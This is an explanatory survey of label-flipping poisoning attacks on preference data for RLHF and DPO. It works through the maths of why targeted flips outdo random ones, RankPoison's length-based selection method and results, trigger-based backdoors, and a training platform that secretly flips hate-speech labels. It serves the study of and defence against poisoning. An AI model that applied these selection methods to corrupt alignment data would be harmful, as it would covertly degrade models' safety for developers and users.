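# Choosing which preference comparisons to flip: targeted selection against random label flipping

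## What is a flipped preference comparison, and what can an attacker gain from one?

A preference comparison is a prompt with two responses and a label that records which response a person preferred. Developers train language models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these comparisons to make the models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. A flip reverses a comparison's label and leaves the prompt and responses unchanged. An attacker who can flip only a few labels has to choose which ones, and researchers have published a range of methods for doing so since 2023. The measure of each method is how much more damage it does than flipping the same number of labels at random.

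Suppose a prompt asks how to keep cut basil fresh. One response recommends standing the stems in a glass of water at room temperature. The other recommends the refrigerator, where basil leaves turn black. An annotator, a person paid to label such data, marks the first response as better. After a flip, the training set contains the same prompt and responses, but the label favours the second. Nothing in the text looks wrong, and a reader might assume the annotator didn't know how to store basil.

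### How labels become behaviour

Most training methods connect labels to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

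Only the difference between the two scores counts. When $y_w$ is the response that the label prefers, that difference is the reward margin. If the glass of water scores 2 and the refrigerator 1, the margin is 1 and the annotator's choice has a probability of about 0.73. Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels probable, by minimising the average of the negative logarithm over all $n$ comparisons:

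$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Flipping the basil comparison's label raises its contribution to the sum from 0.31 to 1.31, and training can lower that contribution only by moving the two scores in the wrong direction.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the procedure at OpenAI at first hand. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO),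 adjusted the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. The usual objective for this last step is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model (the "policy"), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this step, and the second term charges a price, set by $\beta$, for moving away from it. Without the penalty the model can drift towards text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. The prompts in this step carry no human labels, so a flip reaches the language model only through the scores it has distorted.

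Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best policy for the objective above has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

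$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The remaining term, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses it in place of $r$ in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the glass-of-water answer and halved that of the refrigerator answer, the implicit reward margin is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. Under DPO, a flipped label affects those probabilities without a reward model in between.

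### An attacker who can change only labels

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) allow the attacker to reverse at most $B$ labels and change nothing else. $B$ is the flip budget, and the poison rate is the share of all comparisons that the attacker actually flips. The attacker can't edit the prompts or responses because whoever runs the collection normally fixes them before asking for preferences. Other attacks assume more access. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), for instance, the attacker adds new comparisons written for the attack. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset, which is why it matters so much which ones they select.

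Ordinary datasets also contain wrong labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) distinguish this noise, which comes from annotators' errors and limited expertise, from targeted attacks, in which an attacker chooses the flips to move training towards a particular result.

Annotators are the most obvious potential attackers because they produce the labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) models the attacker as a malicious annotator and calls this "arguably the most realistic scenario". Such an annotator can flip a comparison without breaking into anything, by giving the opposite of the honest answer. Wu and colleagues describe other routes, including fake accounts, bribed annotators and malware that submits answers on a user's behalf. *LLM Misalignment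 via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform that reverses labels on a topic its operator chooses.

A small team of annotators makes the problem worse. Wu and colleagues give the example of PKU-SafeRLHF, the open safety dataset behind their language-model experiments. They say it has about 330,000 question–answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four annotators with average workloads could poison nearly 6% of the data. Those counts match a closely related dataset, BeaverTails. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports over 70 crowdworkers, 333,963 question–answer pairs with safety labels, and 361,903 preference comparisons. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports over 28 annotators and a process that combined human and AI labelling. The general point holds despite the mix-up, since four people would be 14% of a team of 28, and would have been 10% of OpenAI's 40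 contractors.

Four annotators who control 6% of a dataset can flip only the comparisons assigned to them, whereas many published selection methods let the attacker search the whole dataset. But to poison 1% of the dataset, they would reverse only about one in six of their own labels and answer the rest honestly, which would help them avoid notice. They would also face some checks. For BeaverTails, a quality-control department re-evaluated the annotations, and a fixed rule ranked every response labelled harmless above every response labelled harmful, so flipping a comparison between the two would have broken the rule. Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison.

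### What the flips are for

An attacker can benefit only from flipping comparisons whose reversal would favour their goal. These comparisons form the eligible pool, and its size varies greatly between goals.

Wu and colleagues study promotion and demotion, which raise or lower the learned score of chosen target responses relative to all others. An attacker might promote a harmful answer, or demote one that gives accurate information about vaccines. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead targeted a trait, trying to make the model write longer answers to all prompts, since commercial services commonly charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). The eligible comparisons are those in which the annotator preferred the shorter response, because flipping any of the others would teach the model to write shorter answers.

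Uniform random flips come from the whole dataset, and many of them have no effect on the attacker's goal or work against it. The random baseline in *RLHFPoison* draws only from the pool of eligible comparisons, so it is already partly targeted and harder to beat than uniform random flipping.

Wang and colleagues chose length partly because it has little to do with safety. Other attacks target the safety training itself. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues reversed harmlessness labels so that DPO would train the model to favour harmful responses. *SAFER* (2025) flips between 0.5% and 5% of labels to damage a reward model's judgement of safety without harming its judgement of ordinary chat.

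The most demanding goal is a full target policy, which completely specifies how the trained model should respond. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) looks for the fewest flips that bring the trained model within a set distance of such a target. Kusaka and colleagues pursue a similar aim and note that the attacker can reach only policies that are optimal under some reward function the victim's reward model can represent. (*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies the same goal for an attacker who writes new comparisons.) An attacker who flips labels to reach a full target policy has no simple pool of eligible comparisons, because a flip that looks useless alone may cancel an unwanted side effect of another.

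Finally, an attacker may want a model that behaves normally until a trigger, a particular pattern in the prompt, switches on the planted behaviour. Planting a trigger usually means editing prompts as well as labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues edited both in the triggered half of their experiments, following *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), so those results do not come from changing labels alone. Such an attack is still plausible, because in the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the same annotator chose the prompt and ranked the two responses.

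The distinction matters when comparing results. The best-known figure from Pathmanathan and colleagues, harmful behaviour after poisoning 0.5% of the data, comes from the triggered attack. When they left the prompts unedited, they compared poison rates of 25% and 50%. An attacker can use a trigger without editing prompts by choosing one that many prompts already contain. Wang and colleagues did this with the word "How" at the start of a question.

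### Choosing the flips

Whatever the goal, the attacker wants the set of flips that leads to the most useful model once the victim has trained on the altered data in the ordinary way. In symbols,

$$\max_{A:\ |A| \le B}\; G\big(\hat\theta(A)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(A) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D_A).$$

$A$ is the set of flipped comparisons, $D_A$ the dataset after the flips, $L$ the victim's training loss and $\hat\theta(A)$ the parameters that training produces. $G$ measures how well those parameters serve the attacker. For promotion, it can count the sampled responses that the target outscores. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation depends on the result of the victim's training, which is itself an optimisation.

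An attacker can't try every possible set of comparisons to flip. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 comparisons out of 1,000, and each would need its own training run. The dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues used has 42,537 comparisons, and the number of ways to choose 0.5% of them, or 212 labels, has nearly 580 digits. A single experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model took Wang and colleagues about eight hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

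Choosing which comparisons to flip is hard even when the attacker does not have to retrain the model to test each choice. Yang and colleagues study a simplified form of DPO in which each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, so an attacker can add up the shifts. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is still NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the dataset. Practical methods therefore score comparisons one by one or approximate the bilevel problem with gradients.

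### Measuring success and stealth

The measure of an attack's success depends on the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues report how often the target response outscores others under the poisoned reward model, and they make the test hard by promoting the responses that a clean reward model scores lowest. For attacks that favor longer responses, Wang and colleagues record the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the longer response higher, the average length of the language model's answers, and the share of prompts on which the poisoned model writes more than a clean one. Pathmanathan and colleagues grade harmfulness with a reward model trained on clean data and with ratings from GPT-4. For attacks that aim at a full target policy, the measures are the remaining distance from the target and the number of flips used.

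An attack that succeeds on the reward model may not succeed on the language model trained with it. Wang and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three passes over the data. The one trained for a single pass favoured longer responses most often, but the language model trained with it using PPO gave the shortest answers of the three. Results measured only on the reward model are therefore weaker evidence than results that also cover the language model's output.

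Stealth usually means that the trained model still looks normal. Wu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons does not fall much. They check this after the attack and do not use it to choose which comparisons to flip. They argue that even a fall of more than 10% need not discredit the data, because people disagree about preferences anyway. Ji and colleagues provide some support for this, since their crowdworkers agreed on only 62% of helpfulness preferences and 61% of harmlessness preferences. The tolerance is still generous, because disagreement explains low accuracy but not a sudden drop, and a developer who could compare the results with an earlier, clean training run would have reason to investigate such a drop.

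Wang and colleagues apply a stricter test suited to their goal. They check whether the reward model still scores safer responses higher, and they use a separate moderation model to count the harmful answers the language model writes. An attack can pass all these tests and still leave flipped labels that stand out in the dataset, so an auditor or automatic filter could find them before training.

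## What does one flip change in training, and why do random flips change so little?

Flipping the basil comparison raised its contribution to the training loss from 0.31 to 1.31. The increase, 1, is the comparison's reward margin. The same holds for every comparison, because for any margin $m$

$$-\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + m.$$

A flip adds a single term to the loss, and that term is simple enough to show which way the flip pushes the model. It also explains why fifty random flips change the model much less than fifty targeted ones.

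### The push from one flip

A linear reward model represents each response by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and scores it by a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. An ordinary reward model is linear in this sense if the developer trains only its last layer. For a linear model, the margin of a comparison is $m = w \cdot d$, where $d = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ is the feature difference.

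Training changes $w$ in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Before the flip, the comparison contributes $-(1-\sigma(m))\,d$ to the gradient. After the flip it contributes $\sigma(m)\,d$. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

$$\sigma(m)\,d + (1-\sigma(m))\,d = d.$$

Both contributions depend on the current weights, but their difference is always $d$. Flipping the basil comparison at a margin of 1 changes its contribution from $-0.27d$ to $0.73d$. If the model had already learned the comparison well and had a margin of 4, the contribution would go from $-0.02d$ to $0.98d$.

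Suppose the glass-of-water answer is one unit more accurate than the refrigerator answer and two units less detailed, so $d = (1, -2)$. The flip adds this vector to the gradient. Training steps in the opposite direction, so the weight on accuracy goes down and the weight on detail goes up. An attacker who knows the features can work this out before training starts.

In their attack paper, Yang and colleagues prove the same result for DPO when the language model is log-linear, meaning that each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The shift is then $\beta d$. Because it again doesn't depend on the current parameters, they can search for the smallest set of flips that succeeds.

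Real language models are not log-linear. For a neural network trained with DPO, Yang and colleagues show that the shift is

$$\beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

which is just as exact but changes as training proceeds. The attacker now needs a gradient computation through the network for every comparison, and the result is reliable only near the parameters at which they computed it. In RLHF, the effect on the language model also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

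### Why random flips mostly weaken what the model learns

It is possible to split the loss for one comparison into a part that depends on the label and a part that does not:

$$-\log\sigma(m) = \log\big(e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2}\big) - \frac{m}{2}.$$

The first term is the same for $m$ and $-m$, so no flip can change it. With a linear reward, the second terms add up to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w \cdot S$, where $S = \sum_i d_i$ and each $d_i$ is a feature difference signed according to its label. The labels affect training only through $S$, so two sets of labels on the same responses produce the same trained weights if they have the same $S$. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) proved this for linear models and a family of losses, including the logistic loss used here, in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*.

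A flip replaces $d$ with $-d$ in the sum, so flipping two comparisons with opposite feature differences leaves the sum unchanged. Flips with the same feature difference add up in full. A hundred of them, each of length 1, give a total push of length 100. If the hundred pointed in random directions, their total would typically have a length of about 10, because it grows only with the square root of their number.

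Feature differences in a real dataset do not point in random directions, since annotators agree about many of the things they like. $S$ is what remains after their disagreements cancel. If an attacker flips a share $p$ of all comparisons uniformly at random, each term keeps its sign with probability $1-p$ and reverses with probability $p$, so the expected sum is

$$(1-p)S - pS = (1-2p)\,S.$$

Randomly flipping 5% of the comparisons multiplies the sum by 0.9. Every feature loses the same proportion of its support, and none reverses direction until the attacker flips more than half the dataset. This usually makes the weights smaller.

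If every weight in a reward model halves, the model still ranks every pair of responses in the same order. However, the language model trained with it learns the same preferences less strongly, because halving the reward $r$ has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that random flips shrink the fitted weights without changing their direction, provided that the feature differences are spread symmetrically and the data are unlimited. With limited data, random flips also make the direction less accurate. In their simulations, an ordinary fit had an average angle error of 0.15 with correct labels and 0.38 with random flips, over flip rates from 10% to 40%. At the same rates, flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference raised the error to 0.59.

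Luo and colleagues also describe flips that deliberately rotate the weights. An attacker picks a false set of weights and flips exactly those comparisons whose labels differ under the false and true weights, so that the labels fit the false set. If the feature differences are spread evenly over a ball and the original labels contain no errors, rotating the weights by 18 degrees requires flipping only 10% of the comparisons. Flipping 10% at random would multiply the expected value of $S$ by 0.8 without changing its direction.

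### An example with 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a dataset has 900 comparisons that test feature A and 100 that test feature B. A might be clear writing, which matters for most prompts, and B a warning about danger, which matters for few. The two responses in each comparison differ only by one unit of the feature being tested. In both groups, 90% of the comparisons are "agreeing", meaning that the label favours the response with more of the feature.

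The fitted weight for each feature is the one that makes the predicted agreement match the recorded agreement. For both features that is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, or 2.20. An attacker wants the model to dislike warnings, so they need to make B's weight negative. Here is what 50 flips achieve on average:

| How the attacker picks the 50 flips | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No flips | 2.20 | 2.20 |
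| At random from all 1,000 comparisons | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| At random from the 100 that test B | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Only from the 90 agreeing comparisons that test B | 2.20 | −0.41 |

Of 50 uniform random flips, about 45 fall in group A and five in group B. Agreement in both groups drops to $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$, which gives a weight of $\ln(0.86/0.14) \approx 1.82$. Because B is small, chance affects it more, but not enough to help the attacker much. In most draws B gets between three and seven flips, and even seven flips of agreeing comparisons would leave its weight at 1.59.

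When all 50 random flips fall inside group B, about 45 reverse agreeing comparisons and five reverse disagreeing ones. The five cancel five of the others, so the group ends with about 50 labels on each side. If an attacker flips 50 agreeing comparisons instead, no flips cancel, and the group ends with 40 labels in favour of warnings and 60 against, which gives a weight of $\ln(40/60) = -0.41$.

Reversing B takes 41 chosen flips, which leave 49 agreeing labels out of 100. With uniform random flips, the expected agreement is $0.9 - 0.8p$, which falls below one half only when $p$ is above 50%. That would take more than 500 flips in expectation, and A would have reversed by then too. So no rate of uniform random flipping can be expected to make the model disfavor warnings while keeping its preference for clear writing.

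The attacker's advantage here is about twelve to one, but it depends on how rare B is. If only 10 of the 1,000 comparisons tested B, five chosen flips would reverse it, while uniform random flipping would still take more than 500. If 500 tested B, the attacker would need 201 chosen flips, and the advantage would shrink to about two and a half to one. A claim about how many times better targeted flips are than random ones is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the targeted group.

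Rarity also affects how far a flip moves a feature's weight. Flipping one agreeing comparison shifts the gradient by exactly the same amount in A as in B, but A's weight falls from 2.20 to 2.18, while B's falls from 2.20 to 2.09. B's weight moves further because less other data bears on the same feature.

### Two meanings of "random"

A paper could use either the second or the fourth row of the table as its random baseline. Suppose a new selection method picks 50 agreeing comparisons from group B. It looks very strong compared with uniform random flips, giving B a weight of −0.41 rather than 1.82. But it shows no benefit over random flips from the eligible pool, which here consists of the 90 agreeing comparisons in group B, because every comparison in that pool is equally useful.

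In the example, most of the attacker's advantage comes from knowing which comparisons concern warnings. In real eligible pools, some comparisons have larger feature differences, or differences more closely aligned with the attacker's goal, so a good method can still beat a random draw from the pool. Measuring that extra gain separately requires a baseline drawn from the eligible pool, like the one in *RLHFPoison*, because a uniform baseline combines it with the gain from finding the pool.

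In their later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues trained log-linear DPO on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. They flipped 30% of the labels, a rate they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained policy had moved from one trained on clean labels, using the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Uniform random flips gave a divergence of 0.041, with almost no variation over ten draws. Flipping the comparisons with the longest feature differences gave 0.155, and flips chosen to reach a target policy gave 0.289, seven times the random figure. The divergence doesn't measure the quality of the policy's answers.

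Some of the random flips in that experiment could not have had any effect, because the feature difference was zero for 35,256 of the comparisons, or 22%. This is probably because the text encoder read only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and response together, so a long prompt left no room for either response. When Yang and colleagues later compared their defence with removing random comparisons, they drew only from those with a non-zero difference, so the random flips and random removals came from different pools.

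### How much random noise trained models tolerate

Unlike a model with two weights, a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels, so the theory needs checking against real training runs. Luo and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model then judged the trained model's answers against those of a model trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means no loss of quality.

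Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, instead measured accuracy, which is how often DPO's implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in test comparisons. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They also tried flips that depended on response length and taught the model to prefer shorter responses.

| Measurement (%) | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
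|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Win rate, Qwen2.5-1.5B, random flips | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Accuracy, Pythia-2.8B, random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Accuracy, Pythia-2.8B, length-dependent flips | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Accuracy barely changed until the random flip rate reached 30%, but the win rate had already fallen by four points at 10%. Shrinking weights would produce roughly this pattern, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while answer quality also depends on how strongly the model has learned the preferences. The accuracy and win-rate results come from separate experiments with different models and data, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

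The two Pythia rows can be compared more directly. Length-dependent flips at 10% did more damage than random flips at 40%, and brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was slightly higher at 20%, so differences of two or three points probably reflect chance. The gap of more than ten points at 10% is harder to explain by chance. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also studied flips whose probability depends on the comparison, and found that accuracy dropped sharply as the flip rate rose. Standard DPO was among the most sensitive methods.

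Reward models show a similar tolerance of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.843 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. With 25% of the training labels corrupted at random, it scored 0.804. With 100% corrupted, it scored 0.532, close to chance. Reversing every label would have pushed the score far below one half, so "corrupted" here must mean replaced with a random label, and corrupting 25% of the labels makes fewer than 25% of them wrong. Scores on the safety questions stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 at every noise level short of 100%, so an attacker trying to damage a reward model's judgement of safety would gain little from random flips.

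All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the experiments do not show how much random noise today's largest models would tolerate.

A developer who knows the rate of random flips can also repair some of the damage. Random flips at rate $p$ multiply $S$ by $1-2p$ on average, and a method called robust DPO divides by the same factor. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, robust DPO raised the win rate at 30% flips from 34.5% to 40.0%. Their own method, which gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, reached 55.1%.

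The first of these corrections, robust DPO, backfires under targeted flips. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, it multiplies $S$ by 2.5, including whatever the attacker has added to it. Yang and colleagues found that it cut the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010 under random flips, but increased it from 0.289 to 1.079 under flips aimed at a target policy.

Developers train on noisy labels even without an attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as a rule of thumb for most real annotation noise. The 62% agreement on helpfulness among the BeaverTails crowdworkers suggests a higher figure. If two annotators depart from a shared standard independently and equally often, 62% agreement means each departs from it about 26% of the time. Some of those departures are differences of taste, but they enter $S$ in the same way as errors. If 20% of the labels in a dataset are already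 wrong, an attacker who flips 5% of all labels uniformly at random raises the total to only 23%, because some of the flips correct existing mistakes.

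## Can a simple rule about the text pick good flips?

An attacker who wants to push a model in one direction on a measurable trait of the text, such as length, can find eligible flips by comparing the two responses in each pair. This requires no knowledge of the model's features. The best-known method of this kind is RankPoison, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It selects flips mostly by length, with one check that uses a reward model to protect the trained model's safety behaviour.

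### How RankPoison works

To make the model's answers longer, RankPoison first keeps only the comparisons in which the rejected response is longer than the preferred one (the eligible pool).

RankPoison then applies a quality filter. A reward model trained on the original labels scores both responses, and RankPoison keeps the comparisons whose reward margins are closest to zero, up to 25% of the whole dataset. Because a flip raises the loss by the size of the margin, Wang and colleagues treat a large margin as a sign that the flip would damage the original training. Their labels recorded which response was less harmful, so a large margin usually means that one response is much safer than the other.

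Finally, RankPoison flips the remaining comparisons with the largest differences in length until it has used up the flip budget.

Here are five comparisons from an invented safety dataset, with lengths in tokens:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Preferred length | Rejected length | Reward margin |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal | Dangerous instructions | 30 | 180 | 3.1 |
| Brief refusal | Refusal with a lecture | 45 | 130 | 0.6 |
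| Short safety tip | Longer safety tip | 40 | 90 | 0.3 |
| Plain answer | Slightly wordier answer | 55 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Detailed warning | Short warning | 120 | 60 | 0.2 |

The comparison with the detailed warning drops out first because the warning is already the longer response. If the filter keeps three comparisons, it removes the one that pairs the refusal with dangerous instructions. With a budget of one flip, RankPoison then flips the comparison between the brief refusal and the refusal with a lecture, which is 85 tokens longer. Without the filter, it would have flipped the comparison with the dangerous instructions, which are 150 tokens longer than the refusal, and taught the model to prefer them.

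Wang and colleagues justify the last step by citing a technical report that found reward models rank two responses more accurately when they differ more. A more direct reason is that, if length is one of the reward model's features, the gradient from every flip in the pool shifts the weight on length in the same direction, in proportion to the difference in length. A real reward model has no single feature for length, so the difference in tokens only roughly predicts the size of the shift.

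The filter ignores the sign of the margin, so it also removes comparisons in which the clean reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. But flipping some of those comparisons might make the model both safer and more verbose.

### What each step achieved

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They trained reward models on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and then used PPO to train the language model. RankPoison flipped 5% of all labels, and the control flipped the same number at random from the eligible pool. They used a separate moderation model to count harmful answers.

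| Measurement | No flips | Random flips from the eligible pool | RankPoison | RankPoison without the filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 | 116.12 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's (%) | – | 57.09 | 73.10 | 82.41 |
| Harmful answers (%) | 7.41 | 13.65 | 9.90 | 16.67 |
| Reward model scores the longer response higher (%) | 41.52 | 46.06 | 50.17 | 51.67 |
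| Reward model scores the safer response higher (%) | 69.92 | 69.86 | 68.95 | 65.76 |

RankPoison added about 23 tokens to the average answer, roughly twice as many as the random flips, and it did less damage to safety.

The gap would almost certainly have been wider against uniform random flips, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 41.52% of test comparisons, so annotators probably preferred the shorter response more than half the time. If they did so in 58% of comparisons, then out of 100 uniform random flips, 58 would favour the longer response and 42 the shorter one, a net gain of 16 for length. In the control, all 100 favoured the longer response. By this rough count, which ignores how large the differences in length are, the control pushed towards length about six times as hard as uniform random flips would have.

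Removing the filter isolates the effect of sorting. RankPoison without the filter flips the same number of comparisons from the same pool as the random control, and differs only in picking those with the largest differences in length. Sorting added 53 tokens to the average answer, compared with about 10 for random choice. But sorting alone also produced the highest share of harmful answers of any version, 16.67%, probably because many of the largest length differences in safety data are between a short refusal and a long harmful answer.

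The filter removed more than half of that extra length, so an attacker who cared only about length would leave it out. But it also cut the increase in harmful answers from about nine percentage points to two and a half.

Two of the reward-model results are surprising. Even with RankPoison, the reward model scored the longer response higher only half the time. The flips removed its preference for short responses but didn't give it a clear preference for long ones, yet the language model's answers became 36% longer. Random flips hardly changed how often the reward model scored the safer response higher, but they nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy would have thought the random flips harmless and RankPoison slightly worse, although the language model trained with RankPoison was the safer of the two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge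 this mismatch but don't explain it.

Other checks showed little loss of quality. GPT-4 rated the RankPoison model's answers as more helpful than the clean model's on 17.78% of questions, less helpful on 11.61% and equally helpful on the rest. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may have raised the RankPoison model's ratings somewhat.

### How many flips it takes

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison at poison rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. From 3% upwards, RankPoison led to longer answers and fewer harmful ones than the random control. At 1% it had no such advantage, and with either method fewer than half of the answers were longer than the clean model's. Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF withstands poisoning at low rates and that RankPoison needs a poison rate of at least 3%.

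The result at 1% could also reflect an effect too small to detect in a single training run. If the effect were proportional to the number of flips, RankPoison would add four or five tokens at 1% and the random control about two. The published figures don't include the variation between repeated runs, so readers can't tell whether a difference of two or three tokens would exceed it. A share of longer answers below 50% doesn't rule out an effect either, because answers of equal length don't count as longer. In a later experiment on Anthropic's data, random flips left the average length almost unchanged, and 42.74% of answers were longer than the clean model's.

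RankPoison's effect on length also declined at poison rates above 5%. The filter kept 25% of the dataset at every rate, so at 20% the attacker had to flip four out of every five comparisons that passed it, and sorting them by length made little difference. An attacker who wanted to flip more comparisons would have to loosen the filter and accept more damage to safety.

### Other models, datasets and traits

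RankPoison beat the random control in all the other settings that Wang and colleagues tried, though by varying margins. Each cell below lists results in the order of its column heading.

| Setting | Average length: clean / random / RankPoison | Longer than clean (%): random / RankPoison | Harmful (%): clean / random / RankPoison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-7B, answers sampled at random | 72.88 / 83.48 / 97.30 | 59.84 / 70.87 | 7.28 / 15.09 / 10.30 |
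| LLaMA-13B | 68.28 / 76.26 / 84.53 | 64.92 / 73.69 | 4.71 / 12.11 / 5.37 |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.58 / 56.56 / 60.89 | 43.59 / 50.20 | – |
| Anthropic harmlessness data | 42.34 / 42.49 / 55.12 | 42.74 / 69.11 | 20.75 / 27.81 / 20.42 |

On the Anthropic data, random flips from the eligible pool did not lengthen the model's answers and made the model more harmful. RankPoison added 13 tokens with no increase in harm, so its whole gain came from which comparisons it chose from the pool. The attack was weakest on OPT-6.7B, an older open model. Even without poisoning, 40.97% of that model's answers were harmful, and Wang and colleagues reported only length results for it.

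Kusaka and colleagues later used RankPoison with DPO, as the starting point for a method that needs fewer flips. They trained Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 2, again flipping 5% of the labels. Answers became 25% to 44% longer on PKU-SafeRLHF and 55% to 163% longer on Anthropic's data, where the largest increases also varied most between runs. The attack therefore doesn't depend on PPO. The experiments had no random control, so we can't tell how much of the added length came from the selection.

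The same approach works for other visible traits. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favour of responses with more exclamation marks. Exclamation marks then appeared in 76.31% of the model's answers, compared with 1.70% for the clean model. They gave no figure for random flips here either.

In the version triggered by the word "How", the model wrote longer answers than the clean model to 70.15% of questions with that word and 54.37% of those without it.

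RankPoison needs access to the whole dataset. The original version also needs a clean reward model, though a public moderation model worked about as well. A simple defence that removed the comparisons with the highest training loss weakened the attack but did not stop it.

### Selecting by topic

A text classifier can find comparisons about a particular subject, which a count of tokens or exclamation marks can't do. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* tested this with a training platform that secretly works against its users. The user wants a model that produces less hate speech, but the platform runs a classifier over the user's dataset, picks out the comparisons that contain hate speech and flips some or all of them.

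The classifier was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and covered hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion and age. The dataset had 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's data, of which the classifier flagged 25%. The platform flipped between a quarter and all of the flagged comparisons, chosen at random, which amounts to a poison rate of about 6% to 25%. This is how often the resulting reward models agreed with the original labels on test data:

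| Reward model | No flips | 25% of flagged | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT | 65.74% | 63.66% | 62.67% | 59.90% | 59.08% |
| GPT-2 small | 66.65% | 65.61% | 66.00% | 63.01% | 63.36% |

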